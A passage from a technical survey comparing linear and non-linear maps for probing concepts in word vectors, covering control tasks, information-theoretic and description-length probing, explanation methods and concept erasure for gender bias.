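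A similar shortcut probably explains the result for name lengths. "Wolf" differs by one letter from "taste" and by nine from an attribute with a 13-letter name. For "rifle" the differences are zero and eight. The longer name gives the larger difference both times, and the order of the 62 attributes is much the same for most short words. If the correlation compares the order of the attributes within each word, as the description suggests, a map can score well by giving every word nearly the same profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect the many ties in these values, which may also contribute. The same shortcut could inflate the 0.74 for the real attribute values, since some attributes matter for most words. Utsumi's correlations are safer because they compare words within one attribute, where giving every word the same profile would not help.

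In another experiment on the McRae norms, they replaced only each concept's categories. "Raven" lost "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and might get "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building". F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They find this surprising because distributional vectors are known to reflect such categories. But "raven" kept all its other properties, and if categories make up a small share of the norms, corrupting them cannot lower the overall score by much. A separate score for the categories would have been more informative.

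The last row of the table matters most for their argument. PLSR reached only 0.27 even with the McRae norms as input, so we can infer little from BERT's score of 0.25 about how much of the norms its vectors contain. PLSR scored low partly because 67 per cent of the McRae properties belong to a single noun, and no map can learn a property that never occurs in its training data. The small k probably also lowered the score. To predict the 62 Binder attributes from themselves, a map only has to copy them, and a linear regression learns to do this perfectly from 480 words. PLSR must have fallen short of a perfect score because it had to represent the 62 attributes with fewer directions, presumably the same 20 as before. These ceilings therefore apply to a tightly restricted PLSR and would be higher for a less restricted map.

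### Similar neighbours or single properties

Herasimchyk and colleagues propose a different measure, neighbourhood accuracy. It takes the ten words whose predicted profiles are closest to a given word's and counts how many are also among its ten nearest neighbours in the norms.

| What PLSR had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| real norms | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| random numbers | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
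| random properties | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| differences in name length | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| real norms, from themselves | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

Both random controls now score the same, at the level chance would give if neighbours came only from the tenth of the words set aside for testing, since 10 out of 53 is 0.19 and 10 out of 443 is 0.02. Name lengths score slightly better than chance. This effect may be real, because long words more often consist of several tokens, and averaging their vectors leaves traces in the result.

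They conclude that these maps detect geometric similarity rather than individual properties. Words that are close together in BERT's space also tend to have similar profiles in the norms, but this doesn't tell us which properties make them similar. Suppose a map has learned to recognise animals, and most animals in the training data have tails. It will correctly predict that a new animal such as "otter" has a tail, even if the vector encodes nothing about tails, but it will wrongly predict the same for "frog".

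This is a good argument against concluding from an average score that a vector encodes a property. Whether it applies to a particular concept depends on the test words. Sommerauer and Fokkens's smaller "dangerous" set contains many similar but harmless words, so a map that only recognises a broad category would not do well on it, yet both of their classifiers did. A map that passes such a test is detecting something more specific than "animal", although it may still be relying on a correlate of danger, such as how often a word occurs near "attack".

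### How many random labellings a linear map can fit

PLSR is linear, so a linear map gives no protection against misleading scores. It can even memorise, since a weighted sum can fit random labels if it has at least as many adjustable values as there are words. Here it has 769 values for 541 words. Every one of the 2⁵⁴¹ ways of labelling the words "yes" or "no" is therefore linearly separable if the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane and so on. (A few McRae nouns break this condition, because two meanings of one spelling share a vector.)

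With 300 dimensions there are too few adjustable values for this argument, but Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact number. Of the 2ᴺ labellings of N points in general position in d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate

2 · [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The six words of the toy vocabulary lie on a circle, so no three are on a line, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of 64 labellings. "Furniture" is one of the 32, and "dangerous" is not.

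Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ gives the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 coin tosses. For 541 words in 300 dimensions, this means at most 300 heads in 540 tosses. The expected number is 270, with a standard deviation of 11.6, so the probability is about 99.6 per cent, and almost any random concept would be linearly separable. For the 44,250 training words of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, the probability is practically zero.

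Cover's theorem concerns the fit to the words used for training. If coin tosses decide the labels, no map can predict the label of a 542nd word with more than 50 per cent accuracy, however well it fits the other 541. The score of 0.01 for random numbers illustrates this. So separating a few hundred dangerous words from harmless ones with a flat boundary is no evidence about the vectors, but correct predictions for unseen words do show that the labels follow some pattern in the vectors.

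### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from its ELMo vector. ELMo is a language model from 2018 that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well even in testing if it identifies each word from its vector and has memorised the word's usual tag.

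To measure this ability, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "cat" gets the tag "adverb", it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can only learn this control task by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech, % correct | Control task, % correct | Selectivity |
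|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the network's greater capacity. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task, which shows that the usual probes were much larger than necessary. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain them, didn't help. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since it got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

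They don't recommend linear probes for everything. In a second task, finding the word on which another word depends grammatically, the best network was more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8 against 91.0 per cent), even after they had tuned both for selectivity. They conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a probe's success comes from the vectors. But the original control task doesn't help with word2vec or GloVe vectors if all the test words are new. The task gives each word a random tag, and no probe can predict the tag of a new word better than chance, so selectivity adds no information beyond the probe's accuracy.

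A better control for word vectors would target the shortcut that a map might really use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has such a control for a different problem. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from one point of a language model's reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the position's success rate and destroys everything else. The real probes beat it by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.)

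For "dangerous", one could shuffle the labels separately within animals, tools and foods. A map trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that animals are dangerous more often than foods. If the map trained on the real labels did no better on new words, its predictions would depend only on recognising each word's category.

### Memorising typical category words

A related problem affects maps that judge pairs of words. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether the first word of a pair is a kind of the second, as in (cat, animal). Omer Levy and colleagues argued in 2015 that such classifiers often learn only that "animal" is a typical category word, because it appears in so many correct pairs. They called this lexical memorisation. A classifier that has learned only this also accepts (banana, animal).

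A linear classifier that receives the two vectors side by side cannot avoid this. Its score for the pair (x, y) is a · x + b · y + c, so

s(cat, animal) + s(banana, fruit) = s(cat, fruit) + s(banana, animal)

If the two correct pairs on the left both score above zero, their sum is positive, so at least one of the wrong pairs on the right must also score above zero. A network can avoid this error because the effect of y on its score can depend on x. The simpler map is therefore more misleading here, although a network may also take the shortcut if it works on the training data. The usual precaution is to keep the words in the test pairs out of the training pairs.

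Concept maps such as NVC take one word at a time and have a separate output for each concept, so they don't have this exact problem. But they can still learn which concepts are common labels. The odd "song" and "band" in NVC's profiles of "mafioso" and "Jealousy" may partly reflect how often these labels appear in the training data. Listing each concept's score relative to its average over the vocabulary would reduce this effect.

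### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the question as how much information the vector R carries about the label T, measured in bits. This equals H(T) − H(T|R), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty is unknown, but a probe gives an upper limit on it, because

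information = H(T) − H(T|R) ≥ H(T) − L

where L is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. If half of all words are dangerous, H(T) is 1 bit. A linear map with a loss of 0.40 bits on new words then shows that the vectors carry at least 0.60 bits about danger, and a network with a loss of 0.35 shows at least 0.65. The better probe gives the tighter limit, whatever its size. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

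They also object to control tasks. The best possible probe for a random labelling simply memorises it, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control task gave a misleading result. Its probe works by prompting the language model itself. The probe learned random tags with 74.5 per cent accuracy and had the worst selectivity of those tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite ranking. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe, since the vectors may also make such labels easier to learn.

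However, the information-theoretic definition has the awkward consequence that all embeddings that give each word its own vector encode every concept equally well. The word can be recovered from its vector, so the vector carries exactly as much information about any concept as the word itself, even if the vectors are random. Probing these embeddings therefore reveals facts about words but nothing about the embedding. Pimentel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for BERT, where it is less obvious.

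The definition used by Pimentel and colleagues leaves out how easily a probe can extract information, and their own measurements show the effect of this. They predicted parts of speech in English, where the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Their best probe left 0.64 bits of uncertainty when its input only identified the word, and 0.39 bits when it used vectors from fastText, a relative of word2vec. FastText computes its vector from the word alone, so the vector helped the probe without adding information. FastText places similar words close together, and a probe with limited training data can use this. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the gap and recommend that future work define ease of extraction.

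### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer such a measure. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same list of vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob needs the same probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

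One version, the online code, does this without sending the probe. Alice sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks. For labels with K possible values, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Take a yes-or-no concept and 800 words in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. If the probe needs 0.5 bits per word for the second block, 0.3 for the third and 0.2 for the fourth, the total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 80 = 290 bits. Random labels would cost at least 800 bits on average, since every block consists of new words. A concept that the probe can pick up from a few examples gets a short code.

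The other version, the variational code, includes the description of the probe's weights in the total code length and removes units that don't shorten that total. Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, whose vectors don't depend on context, a network with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags than on real parts of speech.

| ELMo's lowest layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags |
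|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| Variational code, kilobits | 163 | 267 |
| Online code, kilobits | 173 | 302 |
| Units left in the two later layers after pruning | 33 and 49 | 214 and 137 |

Code length is shorter for grammar than for random tags, which indicates that the vectors encode grammar better. The random tags need a longer code because the probe must be much more complex to store them. Accuracy alone ranked the random tags above grammar in eight of ten probe settings, whereas code length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten.

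This measure would be well suited to comparing linear and non-linear concept maps, but most studies that compare them appeared before it. If a network's gain of a few hundredths in F1 came with a shorter total code, the concept's words would have a real non-linear pattern in the space. A longer code would mean that the extra accuracy did not make up for the added difficulty of learning the map. The online code depends somewhat on the training procedure, so both maps would need careful tuning at every block size.

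### Choosing a map for a purpose

*Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same dispute in neuroscience, where researchers map features of a picture or sentence to brain activity or the reverse. It argues that the right map depends on what the researcher wants to know, and most of its cases have a counterpart for word vectors.

If the only goal is to learn whether the data contain any information about a feature, any map that predicts new cases will do. Pimentel and colleagues have this goal, and so does a firm that wants to know whether its word vectors could reveal gender. The firm should try the strongest map it can train. Comparing two representations requires a restricted map, because a powerful one can transform the first into the second and hide the difference between them. To interpret individual weights, the map should be linear and preferably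 have few nonzero weights.

Another aim is to find out what information a later stage could use. Researchers often use a linear map to stand in for the next brain area, and it is a reasonable stand-in for a classifier whose first layer takes weighted sums of a word vector's numbers. Ivanova and colleagues warn that linearity is a crude criterion even for this aim. A linear map can read the orientation of a line from accidental regularities in brain scans of the visual cortex, although no neuron could use those regularities in that form. The brain and the later layers of a classifier can also compute non-linear functions of their inputs.

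They recommend measuring how complex a map is, for example by its description length or the number of training examples needed to learn it, instead of classifying it as linear or non-linear. By such measures, a network with two hidden units, like the one that detects a band of values, could be simpler than a weighted sum with 300 carefully chosen weights.

### Non-linear maps and causal claims

Prediction cannot show whether a system uses a concept, so many researchers now intervene on the system. They run a neural network on one input, replace part of its internal vector with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The relevant part may not correspond to particular numbers in the vector, so they first apply an invertible alignment map, then make the swap and apply the inverse map. The alignment map is usually orthogonal,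 like the rotations that make word vectors readable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any invertible function, because any network can then be matched to any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different internal vectors, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, each vector then identifies its input, and an unrestricted map can rearrange the vectors to give every swap the desired effect.

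Trained maps came close to this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear alignment map, swaps had the predicted effect in every test case even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

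A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, or that a map of moderate size will be large enough. In a second task, which compares pairs of inputs for equality, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent for every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for that algorithm.

NVC makes no causal claim, and its map is not invertible, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem would apply if someone extended NVC with an invertible network and offered successful swaps as proof that a translation system uses the concept "furniture". A minimal check would be to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the system. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem but assumes that the system stores its concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity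 to allow beyond linear maps.

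## Explaining a score, reading new points and removing a concept

A concept map that predicts well on unseen words can still be hard to use. A user may want to know what in a word's vector produced its "dangerous" score, score a vector that belongs to no word for the same concept, or remove the concept from the embedding. Linear and non-linear maps behave differently in each case.

Take four words with newly invented vectors in three dimensions, a linear score s and a network n with two ReLU units:

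s(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃

n(x) = r(x₂ − x₃ − 1) + r(x₃ − x₂ − 1)

where r is again the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0. The last column gives the network's gradient, which is how fast n changes as each of the three numbers increases.

| Word | Vector | s | n | Gradient of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | (1, 1, 3) | 9 | 1 | (0, −1, 1) |
| rifle | (1, 3, 1) | 9 | 1 | (0, 1, −1) |
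| chair | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| spoon | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

With a threshold of 5 for s and 0.5 for n, both maps classify "tiger" and "rifle" as dangerous and the other two words as harmless.

### Splitting a score into contributions

The linear score of "tiger" is 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, so the third dimension contributes two thirds of it. This split is exact, and the same weights apply to every word.

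In an ordinary embedding, however, the third dimension has no name, and rotating the space would divide the 9 differently. A split by words is easier to understand. The weights (1, 2, 2) happen to be the average of the two dangerous vectors minus the average of the two harmless ones. For a new word such as "wolf", with the vector (0, 1, 3), the score is therefore

½ tiger · wolf + ½ rifle · wolf − ½ chair · wolf − ½ spoon · wolf = 5 + 3 − 0 − 0 = 8

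"Wolf" gets a high score mainly because its vector resembles that of "tiger". Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights also learns a weight vector that is a linear combination of the training vectors, so its scores can be split by training word in the same way.

No single set of weights on the dimensions explains the network's score for every word. Raising x₂ lowers the score near "tiger" but raises it near "rifle". The two gradients cancel in every dimension, so averaging them would make every dimension look irrelevant. A gradient also describes only small changes. Raising the x₂ of "tiger" from 1 to 3 lowers the network's score from 1 to 0, but raising it to 5 brings the score back to 1. The gradient for "chair" is zero, so it doesn't show what would make the network score the word as dangerous.

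A standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the word and multiplies it by the change in each dimension. The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores. From the zero vector to "tiger", the second unit is active on half of the line, so the average gradient is (0, −0.5, 0.5) and the contributions are 0, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 1. If the baseline is "rifle", all three contributions are zero because the gradients at the two ends cancel. Linear contributions also depend on the baseline, but only because one subtracts the baseline's own contributions. With "rifle" as the baseline, the linear contributions are 0, −4 and 4, which at least shows where the two words differ.

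### Concept Gradient

We may also want to explain the output of a system that uses the vectors. Suppose the output is f(x), and we want to know whether more "danger" would increase it. The usual method, concept activation vectors, comes from a 2018 paper by Been Kim and colleagues. It trains a linear classifier for the concept on the system's internal vectors and takes the classifier's weights v as the concept's direction. The output's sensitivity to the concept is the dot product of f's gradient with v, divided by the length of v.

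Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the linear classifier with any differentiable concept function g. Many small moves would raise g by the same amount, and they choose the shortest, which goes along g's gradient. The resulting change in f, per unit of g, is

CG(x) = ∇g(x) · ∇f(x) / |∇g(x)|²

When g is linear, this measure differs from the older one only in dividing by the squared length of v instead of its length, so the two have the same sign.

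Suppose the system in the example outputs x₃. With the linear score as g, the result is 2/9 for every word, so output always rises with danger. With the network as g, the result is 0.5 for "tiger" and −0.5 for "rifle". Both results are correct for their own definition of danger. The network's results are more specific, but a user who wants a general statement about the system has to combine results with opposite signs.

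Bai and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem with two concepts, each the sine of one input, and a target that is a weighted sum of the two. The mean squared error of the estimated importance was 0.0036, against 0.035 for the best concept activation vectors. Over the range they used, from −1.65 to 1.65, both sine functions only rise, so a linear score on the inputs would rank all examples correctly, although they present the concepts as not linearly separable. The experiment therefore shows an advantage in estimating how fast a concept changes, rather than in handling linearly inseparable concepts.

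Their larger test used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as bill shape as concepts. They ranked the attributes by importance for each photograph and counted how many of the bird's real attributes were in the top 30. Concept Gradient found 98 per cent with each of three image networks, while concept activation vectors found between 61 and 73 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives a lead of only 6 per cent, which does not fit these figures.)

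A method scores well on this measure if it finds attributes that the bird has, whether or not the classifier used them, so a good attribute detector would score well without using the classifier at all. The non-linear concept models had another advantage, because Bai and colleagues retrained several layers of the image network to make them, whereas the linear ones used fixed internal vectors. When Bai and colleagues retrained only the final layer, the two methods gave the same result.

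One of their side results bears on POLAR, which uses a pseudo-inverse to compute a word's position on all its axes jointly. When they used a pseudo-inverse to calculate the importance of all 112 attributes jointly, the share found fell from 98 to 31 per cent. This supports the suspicion that joint coordinates agree less well with human judgment than separate scores, although a result for birds may not hold for word vectors.

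### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, assume only that nearby vectors tend to have the same label for a concept, present or absent. They don't assume that the concept has a direction. They argue that an image classifier may separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras linearly without linearly separating striped animals from plain ones, since nothing in its training requires tigers and zebras to be on one side of a plane and lions and cows on the other.

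To measure closeness they use a kernel κ, a function that is large for similar vectors and small for distant ones. The concept density at a point h is

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over examples p with the concept − average of κ(h, q) over examples q without it

Like the linear score, this density is an exact sum of one contribution per example, so a non-linear map can still be explained this way. The sum is slow to compute when there are many examples, so Crabbé and van der Schaar define the concept's region with a support vector machine that uses the same kernel but only some of the examples.

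They then compute TCAR, the share of a class's examples that lie in the region. Its linear counterpart, TCAV, is the share of a class's examples for which a small move in the concept's direction would make the class more likely. The table gives each measure's correlation with the true share of examples that have the concept.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
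| heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison's design favours TCAR because it uses the true share of examples that have the concept as the reference. TCAR estimates this share, while TCAV estimates whether the concept affects the prediction. A classifier could have a high TCAR for wing colour even if wing colour had no effect on its predictions.

The accuracy of the concept classifiers is a fairer test. Each learned from 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it. The kernel version was substantially more accurate than the linear one on new examples, especially in the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that these layers have fewer dimensions, which makes linear separation harder. But in their medical application, with records of 171,942 prostate cancer patients, they used a linear kernel, which recognised the five cancer grades with 90 to 100 per cent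 accuracy.

The main comparisons in both papers use images, heartbeats and artificial data. Trained networks usually beat trained linear maps by only a few hundredths on word vectors, so the gains there may not be as large as those reported here.

### Vectors that belong to no word

Many programs represent a short text by the average of its word vectors, which almost never matches the vector of any word. The same is true of points between two words and of inputs built to activate a unit. As Schwarzenberg and colleagues note, such points "do not have intrinsic meaning", so a reader depends entirely on the map to interpret them.

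The linear score is easy to interpret for averaged vectors because the score of an average is the average of the scores. A text consisting of "tiger" and "rifle" has the average vector (1, 2, 2) and a linear score of 9, the same as each word's score. The network gives the text a score of 0, although it classifies both words as dangerous.

Other non-linear maps classify the point (1, 2, 2) differently from the network. With the kernel exp(−½|h − x|²), the concept density is 0.51 at "tiger" and "rifle" and negative at "chair" and "spoon", so it classifies all four words correctly, as the network does. But at (1, 2, 2) the density is 0.36, which indicates danger. Fitting the training words does not determine what a non-linear map returns between them, whereas any linear score that accepts both "tiger" and "rifle" must also accept the point halfway between them.

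Linear scores that classify the four words correctly can still disagree at points further from those words. For example, x₂ + x₃ with a threshold of 2 also classifies the four words correctly, but at (−10, 2, 2) it is 4, above its threshold, while s is −2, below its own. The user can at least tell in advance how a linear score will change along any path.

Constructed inputs often end up in such remote places. A search for the vector that maximises x₃ would keep increasing x₃ until it was stopped, say at (0, 0, 100). There the linear score is 200 and the network's is 99. If each map ended with a function that squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1, both would give a danger score near 1 to a point that resembles no word. The concept density there is almost zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that a density near zero can mean either that no examples are close or that examples with and without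 the concept balance each other, so a user should also check the distance to the nearest example.

The only evidence for NVC's readings of such points is the smooth path from "listening" to "speaking", since its test set consists of words. One could train several networks from different random starts and distrust any reading on which they disagree, though agreement would not prove a reading right.

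### Projecting out a direction

To remove a linear concept with weights a from a vector x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along a:

x′ = x − (a · x / a · a) a

For "tiger" and a = (1, 2, 2), this gives (1, 1, 3) − (1, 2, 2) = (0, −1, 1). The linear score is now 0 for every word, but x₂ − x₃ has not changed, so the network still gives 1 to "tiger" and "rifle" and 0 to "chair" and "spoon".

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues popularised this operation in 2016 as a way to remove gender bias from word2vec. They computed a gender direction from ten word pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from all words that are not gendered by definition. The vector for "nurse" then no longer had a component towards "she".

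Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 2,500 most male-leaning and 2,500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, excluding explicitly gendered words such as "mother". They then trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel on 1,000 of these words to predict the lean of the other 4,000. Accuracy was 98.25 per cent on the original vectors and still 88.88 per cent on the debiased ones. They also tested GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate. With that coordinate removed, accuracy was 96.53 per cent, compared with 98.65 per cent for ordinary GloVe.

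Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program that sorts job applications can learn from these similarities without using "she".

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten hand-picked gender directions from GloVe vectors, and a linear classifier still recognised a word's gender lean with 80.7 per cent accuracy. Another weighted sum can thus recover much of what a single projection leaves behind, so finding information after a projection does not show that the information is non-linear.

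### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore let classifiers find the directions. Their iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the directions it uses, trains a new classifier on the result, and continues until no linear classifier does better than guessing. After 35 rounds on GloVe, linear accuracy on gender had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. (The perfect score at the start is no surprise, because they had labelled the words by their projection onto the line from "she" to "he".)

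A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, but an RBF support vector machine, the kind of classifier that had shown the earlier debiasing to be incomplete, did no better than chance. The failure of one non-linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been removed.

Linear removal can still help a system that uses the vectors linearly. In one experiment, logistic regression predicted people's professions from the summed fastText vectors of their biographies. INLP reduced the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly, from 0.184 to 0.089, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 78.1 to 73.0 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses alone, so in this experiment they trained each gender classifier on a single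 profession.

INLP can also remove far more than the concept. *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors* (Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov, 2021) applied it to 200-dimensional skip-gram vectors. INLP removed 57 directions before linear classifiers could no longer recognise types of names, and 200 before they could no longer recognise parts of speech. If those 200 directions are independent, removing them reduces every vector to zero.

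Such numbers do not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) argues that stretching the space can change the count, even though it preserves all the information. Other methods also need far fewer directions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) finds that removing one well-chosen dimension is enough to prevent linear classifiers from predicting gender. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages protects about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP does better on a test of biased associations.

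If both groups have the same average vector, every linear score has the same average in both groups. Because logistic regression uses a convex loss, replacing all the scores in a group with their average never increases the group's mean loss. After this replacement, every word has the same score, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant guess. LEACE, a 2023 method, finds the smallest change to the vectors that makes the group averages equal.

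The direction (1, 2, 2) in the example is such a difference of averages. After the projection, "tiger" and "rifle" average to the zero vector, and so do "chair" and "spoon", so no linear score can separate the pairs. A threshold on x₃ − x₂ still gets three of the four words right, because equal averages limit the loss but not the accuracy. The equality holds only for the words used to compute the averages, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that the protection does not automatically extend to new data.

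### Removing what non-linear classifiers can find

A polynomial kernel lets a classifier use products and squares of a vector's numbers. In the example, (x₂ − x₃)² is 4 for "tiger" and "rifle" and 0 for the other two words, so a weighted sum of these products and squares can recover danger after the linear projection. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to remove gender from GloVe by projecting out a direction in this larger feature space. They then trained a network to produce ordinary word vectors whose features match the projected ones. The table shows how accurately two kinds of classifier recovered gender from these new vectors. Chance is about 50 per cent.

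| Kernel used for removal | Classifier with the same kernel and settings, % correct | Network with one hidden layer, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 54 | 97 |
| polynomial | 59 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 97 |

The removal protects fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel but not against a neural classifier. Even changing the settings of a polynomial kernel brought accuracy back to 98 per cent. Against the neural classifier, the non-linear kernels were no better than the linear one. Some of the failure may come from the last step, because the network that produces the new vectors starts from the old ones and only approximates the projection. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that completely removing a non-linearly encoded concept is an open problem.

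*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradient of a neural classifier instead. It moves each vector towards the point where the classifier is undecided, so each word gets its own direction. Suppose the classifier outputs n − 0.5, which makes it undecided where n is 0.5. "Tiger" then moves to (1, 1.25, 2.75), and "rifle" moves in the opposite direction. "Chair" cannot move because the gradient there is zero. The method repeats this step with a newly trained classifier each time.

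A linear projection can also protect against non-linear classifiers if it removes enough. Suppose we project the four words onto the line through (4, 1, −3) and keep only their dot products with that vector. "Tiger" and "chair" both get −4, and "rifle" and "spoon" both get 4. The dangerous words have the same values as the harmless ones, so no classifier can tell the two groups apart. But this projection also removes two of the three dimensions and makes "tiger" identical to "chair".

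Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for projections of this kind. Their method, LEOPARD, adjusts an orthogonal projection to minimize a kernel-based distance between the two groups' distributions, which is zero only if the distributions coincide. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. They tested LEOPARD on GloVe vectors, biographies and tweets and report state-of-the-art results for non-linear removal. The projection preserves the distance between two vectors only if their difference lies within the dimensions kept, so their claim that it preserves distances is too strong. In the example, the distance between "tiger" and "chair" falls from 3.7 to 0.

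Work from 2026 pursues the same aim with more flexible maps. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) directly targets the statistical dependence between the vectors and the concept, including its non-linear part. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees for representations that are independent of the concept but can be combined with it to reconstruct the original vector. If representations were truly independent of the concept, no classifier could use them to predict it, but a program has to learn this independence from a limited sample.

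Removing a concept can also move a vector so far from the natural ones that no map can interpret it reliably. *MANCE* (2026) addresses this by restricting changes to the region where natural vectors lie, and it can be combined with any of the other methods. It also notes that some non-linear removal methods change the number of dimensions, so the edited vector cannot be put back into the system it came from.

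### Using both kinds of map

A linear map is better for explaining scores and reading averages, unless it misses many of the concept's words. In that case, a kernel density is easier to explain than a network because it shows how much each example contributes. Both linear and non-linear maps require checking how far constructed inputs are from real words.

Linear and non-linear methods are both useful for removing a concept. A firm that wants to keep gender out of its job-application classifier could start with a linear projection, which takes little compute and is easy to describe. It should then train several non-linear classifiers, including a neural network, on the edited vectors and test them on words they weren't trained on and within single professions. If these classifiers still recover gender, the firm's own classifier could too if it has hidden layers.

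## Vectors for words in context

Most of the concept maps described so far take one fixed vector per word as input. Language models such as BERT compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so "chair" gets one vector in "she sat on the chair" and another in "the chair opened the meeting". A map can give these two uses different profiles, which no map on word2vec vectors can do. But training labels are harder to find, because concept graphs and feature norms describe words rather than their uses in particular sentences.

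### Labels without sentences

Schwarzenberg and colleagues foresaw this problem when they considered extending NVC to such vectors. They warned that the labels from the concept graph might not carry over, especially if the model splits words into pieces. If the graph lists "chair" under "furniture", a network trained on every occurrence of the word will learn to classify it as furniture even where it means the head of a committee. The model may also split a rare word such as "paella" into two or three pieces, each with its own vector and none with a suitable entry in the graph.

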